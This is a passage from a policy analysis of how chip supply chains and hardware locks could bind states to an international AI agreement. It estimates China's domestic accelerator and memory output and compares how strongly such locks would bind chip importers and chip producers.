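None of the five states considered here has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, as Aarne and Petrie say of all states. Only the Netherlands has a maker of EUV machines, ASML, but the country makes no advanced logic chips, and ASML depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light sources from its own subsidiary in California. China is trying to build the whole chain at home but has no commercial EUV machine of its own.

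Some of these states might still be able to leave an agreement without much harm. Aarne and Petrie's statement concerns the most advanced chips, and a state might accept older ones that it can make with fewer imports. A missing input also matters only if other states withhold it, and only after stocks run out. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together cover nearly every step except the minerals that China supplies. If they left an agreement as a group, a supply cut-off by the remaining members would do little to them at first. The exit cost for the United States therefore depends heavily on what its allies do.

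The following grades assume instead that a state leaves alone and that all foreign supplies stop. The placing of each state is approximate.

| Grade | What the state makes at home | What it has to import | Examples in late 2026 | What happens when imports stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full importer | No significant part of the chain | Accelerators or complete servers | Most states | It gets no new accelerators |
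| Importer with an essential export | Something every advanced fab needs, such as EUV machines or photoresist | Accelerators | Netherlands, Japan | It gets no new accelerators but can withhold its own exports |
| Partial producer | Advanced processors, partly in foreign-owned fabs | Most packaging and HBM, EUV machines | United States | It makes many processors but can complete few accelerators |
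| Broad producer | Processors, memory and packaging | EUV machines, most design software, many materials | South Korea; Taiwan, with foreign-owned memory plants | It keeps producing at first, then output falls as materials and spare parts run out |
| Near-independent producer | Every step, including the tools | Only materials that it can stockpile | None | It keeps producing for as long as its stocks last |

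## How far can China replace imported AI chips with its own?

China makes AI accelerators in large numbers, but they are weaker than Nvidia's, and a substantial part of its 2026 output uses foreign memory. China is the hardest test for a hardware-based exit cost because it has been building accelerators for years without reliable access to the best foreign chips, tools and memory, much as a state that had left an agreement would have to.

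### Chips made in 2026

Huawei designs more AI chips than any other Chinese company, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of them. Huawei's main accelerator this year is the Ascend 950PR. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives a production target of about 750,000 units, which would still fall short of demand. Huawei conceded in September that it could not make enough chips for the Chinese market, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Tom's Hardware).

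Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. These include the 950PR, the older 910C, and the 950DT, a version of the 950 that has faster memory and was due in the last quarter of the year.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower than HBM, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
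| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

The last column shows effective output, the number of chips made adjusted for how much useful computing each delivers. One H100-equivalent is the peak calculating speed of one Nvidia H100. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second in an 8-bit number format, and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so each 950 counts as about half an H100. The 910C does not support that format, so Epoch AI rates it on 16-bit arithmetic, at about 0.8 of an H100. The total is Epoch AI's, and the figures for each chip follow from these ratings.

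Huawei's newer chip, the 950, is therefore slower than the 910C it replaces. Huawei built the 910C from two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 from two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because a smaller share of them come out defective.

Estimates of Huawei's output have varied widely. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, used 400,000 as its main figure for Huawei and 800,000 as an aggressive one. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast 805,000. The market research firm IDC later put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware, which is much closer to McGuire's aggressive figure than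 to his main one.

But many of those chips were Chinese mainly in design. Huawei had used a shell company to get TSMC to make more than 2.9 million dies, in violation of US export controls. A teardown of the 910C also found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Production figures are hard to compare, partly because each 910C needs two dies and some analysts count dies while others count finished chips.

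Other Chinese companies make fewer accelerators than Huawei. J.P. Morgan expected Cambricon, the best known of them, to get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC in 2026 and 450,000 to 480,000 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. McGuire calculates that 300,000 of Cambricon's best chips would provide about 12% as much computing power as 800,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. Alibaba and Baidu also design their own chips. MetaX, a smaller company, says in May it began mass-producing an accelerator made with an entirely domestic process, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

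### How many advanced wafers can China make?

Published figures for China's advanced chipmaking differ by more than a factor of two, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it counts | Recent level, wafers a month | Planned or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper | Output of all Chinese chipmakers at the 7 nm or 5 nm level | Under 20,000 in early 2026 | 100,000 in one to two years |
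| Patel and colleagues | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025 | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Tom's Hardware | Capacity at 22 nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025 | 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026 |

Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives the Nikkei figures without a time period, while Tom's Hardware gives the target of 100,000 as wafers per month. Only the monthly reading is plausible. At a 70% yield, a wafer provides roughly 320 phone processors of the size Huawei uses, so 20,000 wafers a year would make about 6 million processors, too few for the tens of millions of phones Huawei sells.

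The target for 2030 is also unclear. Reuters describes 500,000 wafers of additional capacity, but Tom's Hardware describes a rise to 500,000 in total.

Nikkei and Patel's team seem to be counting the same family of processes, despite the different node labels. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Epoch AI calls it a 7 nm process, while others place SMIC's best chips at the 5 nm level. The 22 nm figure also covers several older generations.

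Some of the remaining difference may come from comparing capacity with output. A fab with machines for 45,000 wafers a month can produce far fewer while it is still tuning its process. But Nikkei's figure is lower even though it covers more companies, and 45,000 wafers at 7 nm would account for nearly all of the broader 22 nm capacity. The SemiAnalysis estimate therefore looks too high as a measure of SMIC's output. "Under 20,000 a month" is the safer figure for present output.

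Even that would be enough for Huawei's accelerators, despite SMIC's poor yields. Yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls exponentially with die area because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² phone processor. If 70% of these worked, the yield for a die of area A would be:

yield = 0.7^(A ÷ 137)

The yield would then be 12% for an 800 mm² die and about 35% for one of the 950's 400 mm² dies. A standard wafer fits roughly 140 of the smaller dies, so it would provide about 50 working ones, enough for 25 accelerators. Huawei's 1.07 million 950s would take some 3,600 wafers a month. If SMIC also had to make every die for the 910Cs, it would need about 5,000 more wafers a month. The 70% is an assumption, but the yield would have to be much lower before wafers became Huawei's main problem.

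J.P. Morgan was more cautious, expecting Huawei to get only 800,000 to 850,000 dies of about 700 mm² from Chinese fabs in 2026, about as much silicon as the 950PR target alone requires. Other chipmakers may also be short of wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that limited capacity at SMIC is a more immediate constraint on China's attempt to replace Nvidia than chip design is. Phone processors need the same production lines.

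Production is also slow. J.P. Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about six months to process a wafer and that packaging takes another two. TSMC needs 90 to 100 days for a comparable wafer and one to two months for packaging.

New fabs may relieve the shortage. Two plants intended for Huawei were due to open in late 2026. ServerNews' *На фоне торговой войны США и Китая Huawei прогнозирует рост выручки* (2026), a Russian article on a Financial Times report, attributes them to SMIC, while Tom's Hardware says that Huawei is adding them but that their ownership is unclear. Once fully running, the plants could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines do now. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei has also bought over $9 billion of chipmaking tools, some for its own fabs and some to take apart and copy.

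### The memory shortage

HBM limits Huawei's chip production more than wafers do. Chinese buyers stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, most of them from Samsung. Seven million arrived in the month between when the US announced controls in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

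CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to make up the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They concluded that Huawei could not make even one million accelerators in 2026 without more foreign HBM.

Huawei got around part of this limit by designing the 950PR without HBM. The chip probably uses memory similar to that in phones, which CXMT already made in quantity. It moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, less than half as much as the 950DT. That suits the first stage of answering a request, when a model reads the whole prompt at once and calculation takes most of the time, but is less suited to the second, when the model writes its answer piece by piece and repeatedly fetches its weights from memory. Adding the 950PRs to the 950DTs with Chinese HBM gives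 990,000 accelerators, about the number Patel's team had thought impossible, although three quarters of them are the more specialised 950PRs.

CXMT's HBM production is growing quickly from a low base. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures that have CXMT devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. In September 2026 the company announced mass production of its fifth generation of ordinary memory. But Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best, and Huawei will have to share the supply with other Chinese chip designers.

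Better accelerators won't necessarily ease the shortage. Huawei has brought its next chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. It will calculate twice as fast as the 950DT but also carry twice as much memory, 288 GB instead of 144 GB. If memory limits production, Huawei gets the same total computing power from either chip. The 970, due in 2028, should do better because Huawei plans to raise its speed by a further 80% without adding memory.

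### Working without EUV machines

China cannot buy EUV machines, so SMIC prints its finest patterns in several passes with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors. SMIC's N+3 process has about half the transistor density of the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead through 2030.

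In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. According to the report, the Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A machine that makes some working chips is still a long way from one that a fab can run all day at a tolerable cost. In its more recent analysis, Epoch AI thinks China will probably not succeed in making advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

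Huawei is also trying to raise density by stacking two layers of circuitry, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone processors, which are small and produce little heat, and does not plan to use the method in an Ascend accelerator until 2030. Much of the equipment for bonding the layers is outside US export controls. The hard part will be yield, because a stack works only if both of its dies work.

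The older machines are imported too. Chinese fabs have stockpiled tools and, according to Patel and colleagues, placed rush orders with Japanese and Dutch suppliers in the months before those countries matched new US controls. But if all foreign parts and servicing stopped, SMIC would gradually decline, as any other fab would.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, worth about 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be just under 4% of that, or at most 6% given the uncertainty in both estimates. Nvidia would ship about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its chips would be on average more than six times as powerful.

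McGuire reached similar results in December 2025 using a different method. He assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026 and that Huawei would make one million in his main scenario or two million in his aggressive one. The total computing power of Huawei's chips came to under 3% of Nvidia's in the main scenario and about 4% in the aggressive one. He expected these shares to fall to 1% and 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. McGuire was arguing for keeping US export controls, so he had a reason to emphasise Huawei's weakness. However, his aggressive scenario gives Huawei more chips than Epoch AI does, and the percentage hardly changes.

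Patel and colleagues are more optimistic about China's logic production. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the dies that Chinese fabs could supply. Those chips would equal about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia. The forecast uses the high estimate of SMIC's capacity and assumes HBM that does not exist, so it is best read as a rough ceiling on what China could make if it had enough memory.

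Peak speed probably overstates how well Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with the 80% its specifications suggest. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and its system of 384 linked 910Cs draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. The gap looks narrower in memory bandwidth, which matters more for some work. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would ship 3.2% as much total bandwidth as Nvidia in 2028, but about 1% as much calculating speed.

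Chinese chips are particularly weak at training. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's when it could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers helping. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, runs well on Huawei's 950PR, but people familiar with the project told the Financial Times that it was still trained mostly on Nvidia chips. Huawei says that tests of the 950DT have gone well and expects many Chinese developers to begin training on it in 2027.

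The comparison with Nvidia matters if China leaves an agreement to win a race against states that can buy Nvidia's chips. It is little help in estimating how soon China could restore the computing power it had before. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which is less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028 but more than ten times Huawei's present output.

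### The domestic share of the Chinese market

Chinese companies supplied either 41% or 66% of their home market in 2025, depending on who was counting. IDC counted accelerator cards: 1.65 million of about 4 million came from Chinese companies, and 2.2 million from Nvidia. The research firm TrendForce divides up the market for AI servers instead. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports its estimates:

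| Share of China's AI server market | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip suppliers | 46% | 56% |
| Chips designed by Chinese internet companies | 20% | 23% |
| Foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |

Analysts at Bernstein also expect Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall to about 8%, from 66% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the share has already dropped to zero. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Chinese and American rules on where buyers could use the chips contradicted each other, and none had shipped at the time of Tom's Hardware's report.

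None of these figures measures how much of its computing power China can make for itself. They classify a chip by the company that sells or designs it, so a 910C with a Taiwanese die and Korean memory counts as Chinese. They also rise when imports fall, even if Chinese fabs make no more chips. Cards also differ in computing power. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power.

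### How long would it take to replace China's foreign chips?

Most of the foreign accelerators in China fall into three groups, the largest of which is smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines evidence from indictments and press investigations about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains with evidence about sellers inside China. Trade data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* provide some support, as they are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

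The second group consists of A800s and H800s, which Nvidia made to comply with earlier US rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China legally imported 38,175 H100-equivalents of A800s and 116,423 of H800s. The third group is about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s, imported before the United States restricted them in April 2025.

Together these come to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents. Varying only the smuggling estimate gives a range of 660,000 to 2 million. The sum leaves out chips bought before the first controls in 2022, chips from other foreign makers, and anything that arrived in 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to around 2.7 million H100-equivalents in total, but that figure also includes Chinese-made chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers.

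Dividing this stock by Huawei's yearly output gives the replacement time:

| Output counted | H100-equivalents a year | Years to replace 1.03 million | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Huawei makes in 2026 | 880,000 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| Only chips with Chinese memory of any kind | 500,000 | 2.1 | 1.3 to 3.9 |
| Only chips with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 8.5 | 5.5 to 16 |

The first row is too optimistic for a state under a supply cut-off, because it relies on foreign HBM that is running out. The second is the best estimate of what China could do with its present output, if the 950PR's memory really is Chinese, but it applies mainly to running finished models. The third row is more relevant for work that needs HBM, but it assumes that output never grows. If CXMT expands as expected, Epoch AI's model projects that Huawei will make nearly 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 from Chinese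 HBM alone, so that year's production would almost replace the foreign stock. Production by Cambricon and the other designers would shorten all of these times slightly, unless they took memory and wafers from Huawei.

The calculation also assumes that an agreement could switch off every foreign chip in China, but owners of smuggled chips would be unlikely to submit them for retrofitting. If an agreement also covered Chinese-made chips, China would have more to replace. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is about a third of its total for China, which implies a stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Replacing that whole stock would take about four years at the rate in the second row.

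Even after the replacement time, China would have fewer chips than if it had stayed in the agreement. The three states in the invented example would have kept a constant number of chips, so their fabs had spare output they could use to catch up. Huawei already sells everything it can make. If China lost its foreign chips, Huawei's production would restore the old total within a few years, but the same production would have raised the total further had those chips not been lost. China would have about 1 million fewer H100-equivalents than it otherwise could have had for as long as the lost chips would have lasted, unless leaving prompted it to build fabs faster.

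China would need less time to make enough chips to train a single forbidden model. If training took the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, Huawei could make enough 950DTs with Chinese HBM in about ten months at its 2026 rate, though the chips would also have to be reliable enough for a training run of that size.

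## Do hardware locks bind mainly the states that import chips?

An importer loses more from a hardware lock, relative to the number of chips it owns, than a producer does, because the producer can replace the chips it loses. In the invented example, State A, which had no fabs, lost ten times as many chip-years over five years as State C, although both signed the same agreement and owned the same number of chips. Critics can therefore object that an agreement enforced through chips would bind importers much more firmly than producers.

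### Theories of dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this kind of imbalance in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that a state gains power over a trading partner from its ability to stop the trade, and that this power is greater when the partner gains a lot from the trade and would struggle to replace it. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two percent of Germany's, so stopping the trade would have badly hurt only Bulgaria.

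Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye later distinguished two kinds of dependence in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is the harm a disruption does before a state changes its policies in response, and vulnerability is the harm that remains after the state has adjusted as well as it can. States A, B and C are equally sensitive to a switch-off, since each loses a million chips on the first day, but State A is much more vulnerable. A lock can therefore deter even a chip-producing state whose government worries mainly about the next few months.

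These theories deal mostly with pairs of states. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, consider whole networks, such as those that carry payments and information. These networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs because large hubs are efficient and newcomers prefer to connect to them. If a state has legal authority over a hub, and domestic laws and institutions that can compel the hub to cooperate, it can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging, but the United States could only watch internet traffic.

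Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet in detail and mention supply chains only as a likely further case. Accelerators seem to fit their theory well, because a few companies dominate the supply and US export-control law reaches many of them. Chip registries and location checks would produce a panopticon effect, and switching off chips or cutting off supply would use a chokepoint.

### Loss per chip and total loss

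An importer's total loss may still be small. Suppose an importer with 50,000 accelerators leaves an agreement and can't replace any of them. Over five years it loses 250,000 chip-years, half of State C's total. But it loses five years of use per chip, compared with six months for State C.

A state with very few accelerators would lose little if a lock disabled them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a Washington think tank's analysis of a January 2025 US export rule, estimated that more than three quarters of AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and 18 allied countries. Many other importers would therefore lose little today. The importers with the most to lose are those that have built, or are planning, large data centres.

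### The United Arab Emirates, India and the United Kingdom

Public figures for these three countries mostly cover approved or planned chips, so they give only a rough idea of what each has installed.

In November 2025 the United States approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to two companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). If these are GB300s, the most powerful Blackwell type, 35,000 of them equal about 133,000 H100s, using the CSIS conversion of roughly 3.8 H100s per GB300. The UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects over a decade.

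India's government said in late 2025 that its subsidised computing programme had about 38,000 accelerators, nearly all of them American designs. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, has announced a 3-gigawatt data-centre campus in Gujarat that CSIS expects to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's densest racks hold 72 of these chips and draw about 130 kilowatts. If a quarter of the campus's power went to cooling and other overheads, the campus could run about 1.2 million chips, equivalent to about 4.7 million H100s. India is building fabs, but for much older nodes than accelerators need.

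The United Kingdom's largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Nscale, a British company, plans to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s, though many of them will be outside Britain. Projects like Nscale's make the dependence partly mutual, because disabling the chips would also hurt the American company that uses them.

All three countries depend on American-designed chips, but the United States has treated them differently. The January 2025 rule put no limit on British purchases. It placed the UAE and India in a second tier, which let each country import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s through 2027. Companies from those countries could eventually have reached about 320,000 if they met strict security requirements and showed they were cutting supply-chain ties with China. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

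### Dependence on the agreement and dependence on the supplier

An importer can depend on its supplier without being firmly bound to the agreement. Suppose that one supplier state signs all the operating licences. Whether the importer keeps its chips then depends on what that state decides:

| | The supplier is content | The supplier objects |
|---|---|---|
| The importer stays in the agreement | It keeps its chips | It may lose its chips although it complied |
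| The importer leaves the agreement | It keeps its chips although it left | It loses its chips |

If the lock tied the importer to the agreement, the outcome would depend on the row. Here it depends on the column.

The state that supplies the chips might also be the one that leaves the agreement. In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions. Farrell and Newman point out that many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some that may have had no presence in the United States. European governments protested and stayed in the agreement, but many European companies left Iran because they could not risk losing access to the American financial system. An AI agreement could end similarly for importers if the state that signed their licences withdrew and told them to withdraw too.

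A supplier can also ask for things that have nothing to do with the agreement. In early 2026 the US Commerce Department drafted a rule for chip exports worldwide. According to a Fudan University analysis based on press reports, projects with more than 200,000 GB300s would have required security assurances from the host government and investment in American AI from the buyer. US officials might also have inspected foreign data centres. Fudan argues that such data centres would become American "enclaves" on foreign soil. The US government withdrew the draft in March 2026. A Chinese university may have reason to portray American policy unfavourably, but CSIS also expected India and the Gulf states to resent depending on Washington's goodwill.

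An importer is safer if any one of several major states can sign its licences, because it then needs only one of them to be friendly. If each bloc can veto the other's licences, the importer could lose the use of its chips by offending either bloc.

### Would importers join to keep their access?

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, thinks hardware locks do bind mainly the states that import chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III of the NPT allows members to export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards. Similarly, members of Belfield's agreement would export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to states that an International AI Agency had found compliant with its safety and security standards. A state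 that lost access could regain it by returning to compliance.

Belfield argues that states would want to join because companies must keep buying new generations of chips to remain competitive. Once the agreement was in place, even a state that had disliked the idea would have an incentive to join. Chip producers, he argues, have other reasons, including alliance with the United States, shared concern about China's capabilities and fear that unregulated states would undercut them. His proposal therefore relies on chip access mainly to bring in importers.

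A state that joins the agreement for access to chips would lose that access by leaving. Access matters most to a state that wants to train frontier models and less to one that mainly runs finished models, which can often run on older chips. Belfield argues from incentives, since nobody has tried such an agreement. The UAE's concessions offer some support because they show that an importer will give up a lot for access, but the UAE made them to a single supplier.

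### Evidence from nuclear sanctions

Nuclear nonproliferation is a better-studied case of a security policy supported by dependence. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) asked whether the threat of US sanctions had stopped states from seeking nuclear weapons. He analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a dataset of US nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes in detail. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) explain in a set of reviews of his later book that his measure of dependence covers trade with the United States, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country.

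Sanctions rarely ended weapons programmes that were already under way, succeeding in only three of 22 cases. But in the late 1970s, after Congress had passed laws that made sanctions a credible threat, states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start programmes. The states that still started them were relatively insulated from sanctions, and the United States usually failed when it sanctioned them. Miller calls this a selection effect, because the policy's successes are programmes that never began and so are harder to see than its failures. South Korea and Taiwan had started programmes before the threat was credible and gave them up under American pressure.

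The same effect would make it hard to judge an AI agreement by counting the states that leave. Those would mostly be states that could bear the consequences, and the count would not include importers that stayed to keep their chips working.

The reviewers found Miller's case for sanctions convincing on the whole, but they questioned how much of the change American threats had caused. The NPT entered into force in 1970, and the main nuclear exporters began coordinating their controls in the mid-1970s. Miller found a similar pattern when he accounted for which states had joined the treaty. However, one reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, noted that the treaty's existence might have changed the behaviour of all states, including those that had not joined.

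Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, argued that Miller neglected the Soviet Union, which had cooperated with the United States to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to either side's allies. If Coe is right, dependence on one superpower restrained its allies partly because the other superpower did not offer them an alternative. An AI agreement might similarly need the cooperation of every major chip producer.

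The dependent states Miller studied also had more to lose than a state that imports AI chips would. South Korea risked losing American military protection, whereas a state whose accelerators stopped working would lose an important industrial input. His results therefore support the claim that dependent states are easier to bind, but they do not show how strongly a chip lock alone would bind them.

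American sanctions in 1977 and 1978 failed to stop Pakistan's weapons programme, and after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington gave nonproliferation a lower priority because it needed Pakistan's help. A state that held the keys to an importer's chips might also overlook the importer's departure from an agreement when it had other priorities.

### The fairness objection

The same rule can bind some members more than others. Belfield expects critics to attack his agreement as they have attacked the NPT, for allowing some states a dangerous capability and forbidding it to others. He names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might resent limits on their access. CSIS similarly says of the January 2025 rule that few second-tier countries were serious contenders at the frontier of AI, but that forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that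 it is unlikely to succeed.

Exit costs give importers another grievance. If a producer left to pursue more powerful AI, importers might remain locked into restrictions that no longer bound the state they most feared. They could reasonably refuse to join without protection, such as a clause lifting the restrictions on their chips if a major producer withdrew.

Belfield replies that a Secure Chips Agreement would offer states that cannot buy advanced chips a way to regain access. This gives restricted states a good reason to prefer the agreement to existing export controls. The agreement offers much less to a country that can already buy the chips, such as the United Kingdom.

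If control of the keys were shared, no supplier could disable an importer's chips on its own. Importers would then depend more on the agreement and less on the supplier. But they would still need the supplier for new chips, and producers could still replace their own chips more easily. Ansari rates such joint approval as speculative, so importers could not count on it soon.

A second remedy is guaranteed access for members that comply. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller writes that a threat deters only if a state believes it can avoid the punishment by complying. He thinks the United States has damaged this belief. It kept sanctions on Iraq after Iraq dismantled its banned weapons, backed the air campaign that overthrew Libya's Muammar Gaddafi eight years after he gave up his weapons programmes, and reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence of continued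 compliance. An importer that expected similar treatment would have less reason to stay in an AI agreement.

The International Atomic Energy Agency guarantees access to reactor fuel by keeping a reserve in Kazakhstan for states whose normal supply fails for political reasons. A reserve of AI chips would be less useful because the chips would soon fall behind newer ones. A guarantee of access to chips would probably have to be a claim on future production, which only the producers could honour.

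A guarantee that applies only to members raises the exit cost because a state that leaves loses it. The state would still keep the baseline of permitted computation that Aarne and Petrie consider.

A third remedy is to reward importers for joining. Belfield's agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI as well as monitor compliance. Saunders and colleagues include Coe's warning that rewards work only if they are credible and conditional on compliance. In his view, American offers to France and Pakistan failed because both expected the rewards whether or not they stopped seeking nuclear weapons.

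None of these remedies would make the hardware bind producers as firmly as it binds importers. Producers might have to accept limits on their fabs or other commitments in exchange.

### Buying from a producer outside the agreement

An importer without a fab can still escape hardware locks if someone else will sell it chips. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as the ability to exploit a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system". An importer with an outside supplier can leave that system. This is the main weakness in the claim that the locks bind importers more firmly, and China is the obvious supplier to consider.

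China has offered accelerators abroad, but the known quantities are small. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, but her office withdrew the statement about a day later. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered older Ascend chips, probably in the low thousands, to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a deal. Later that year, Huawei said it planned to sell newer Ascend chips in South Korea in 2026. Huawei evidently wants to export, but these reports do not establish that it could supply a large importer.

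Huawei's limited capacity is the main obstacle, since it cannot meet demand even in China. In early 2025, CSIS expected China to put its domestic needs first. The following table assumes that Huawei nevertheless sets aside a tenth of its estimated 2026 output, or 88,000 H100-equivalents a year, for one foreign buyer.

| Chips to replace | H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Time needed |
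|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,400 | 0.6% | 3 weeks |
| India's subsidised programme, counting each chip as an H100 | 38,000 | 4% | 5 months |
| US approval for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | 133,000 | 15% | 1.5 years |
| Reliance's planned campus, if filled with GB300s | 4.7 million | More than five years' output | More than 50 years |

These times are rough estimates, because peak speed overstates how well Huawei's chips perform and many of them would be the more specialised 950PRs. But the table suggests that China could already replace a small importer's locked chips if it had a political reason to, while an importer with very large data centres would have to wait much longer.

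Customers who switched suppliers would also have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips, retrain staff and reorganise their data centres. CSIS expected these costs to keep second-tier countries with American suppliers as long as complying cost less than switching, other chips remained too inefficient, and China's AI industry developed no faster than Washington expected.

The United States has also used its legal reach to discourage buyers from switching. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with restricted American technology. The warning rests on General Prohibition 10, which, as Fudan University explains, forbids anyone who knows of an export violation from taking part in transactions involving the item. A bank or cloud company with American business might therefore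 avoid a data centre full of Huawei chips, even in a country that had left the agreement.

Who joins the agreement largely determines whether an importer that leaves can buy chips elsewhere. Belfield thinks an international AI agency would more likely begin with American allies and leave China out. China would then be free to sell to any importer that left. The United States and China would both lead the agreement in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so an importer would have no large outside supplier unless one of the two withdrew or cheated. An importer that turned to China would then depend on China, which could stop deliveries or build locks into its own chips.

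China's limited export capacity may not protect the agreement for long. If Huawei reached even the low end of Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for 2030, a tenth of its output would take about six weeks to replace all the chips the United States approved for the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

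## How long do the chips a state already owns stay useful after it leaves?

A supply cut-off leaves a state with the chips it already has, so the effect of the cut-off depends on how long those chips stay useful. Most of them would probably still work after five years. But if other states kept adding chips at the recent rate, the state that left would lose more than half its share of the world's AI computing power in the first year.

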